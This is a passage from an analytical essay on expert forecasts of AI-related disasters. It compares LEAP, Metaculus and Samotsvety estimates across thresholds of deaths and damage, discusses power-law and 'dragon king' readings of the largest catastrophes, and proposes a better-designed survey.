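LEAP's experts also gave a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the pace of AI progress, of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Set against their 62% for the smaller event, this implies that between one in 96 and one in 19 of the disasters with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would grow into a catastrophe on that scale. A power law with alpha = 0.5 would give about one in 4,000. (The comparison is rough, since the 62% didn't assume either pace of progress.)

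Connecting the two forecasts would take an alpha between 0.18 and 0.28, which is lower than almost any in the records of epidemics, blackouts or cyberattacks. A more natural reading is that the experts see the largest catastrophes as a separate kind of event, like Sornette's dragon kings, rather than as very large industrial accidents. In that case, forecasts for 50 deaths are of very little use for estimating the risk of losing a tenth of humanity, and vice versa.

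### What is left after matching the thresholds

Much of the disagreement about which domain comes first arises because the forecasts concern disasters of different sizes. Goedecke's agent, LEAP's infrastructure failures and Samotsvety's wars or runaway AI could each come first at its own size threshold. Likewise, experts can rank overreliance eighth as a concern and 20th by severity without contradicting themselves.

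The disagreement about pace only partly goes away. The rate for the lower Metaculus question is more than eight times LEAP's. The rate for the higher one is 2.7 times LEAP's, but that question is still harder to satisfy than LEAP's, so the gap would be larger if the questions matched exactly. The remaining gap must come from differences between the forecasters, the eight months between the two sets of answers, or how each group understood the words. If Metaculus forecasters counted the knock-on costs of a disaster as "economic damage" and LEAP's panel did not, that alone could explain much of the gap.

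LEAP and the worked forecast still differ about infrastructure and biological weapons at the 50-death threshold. The difference depends mainly on what share of infrastructure accidents AI will cause. Safety investigators could start measuring that share now by recording whether an AI system was running or advising on the equipment that failed.

At the highest thresholds, forecasters disagree about AI itself. LEAP's experts gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all such catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and roughly 30% in the slow one. The experts also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe, so two of them could foresee the same nuclear war and classify it differently. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in every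 route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the older dangers would remain largely separate.

A better survey could separate these causes. It would ask one group of forecasters about 10, 50, 1,000 and a million deaths, with the same closing date and the same rule for what counts as one event, and would ask about dollar losses separately. At each threshold, the forecasters would also divide 100 points among the domains. The answers would show each forecaster's crossover thresholds, and anyone who gave a larger disaster a higher probability than a smaller one could correct the mistake before publication.
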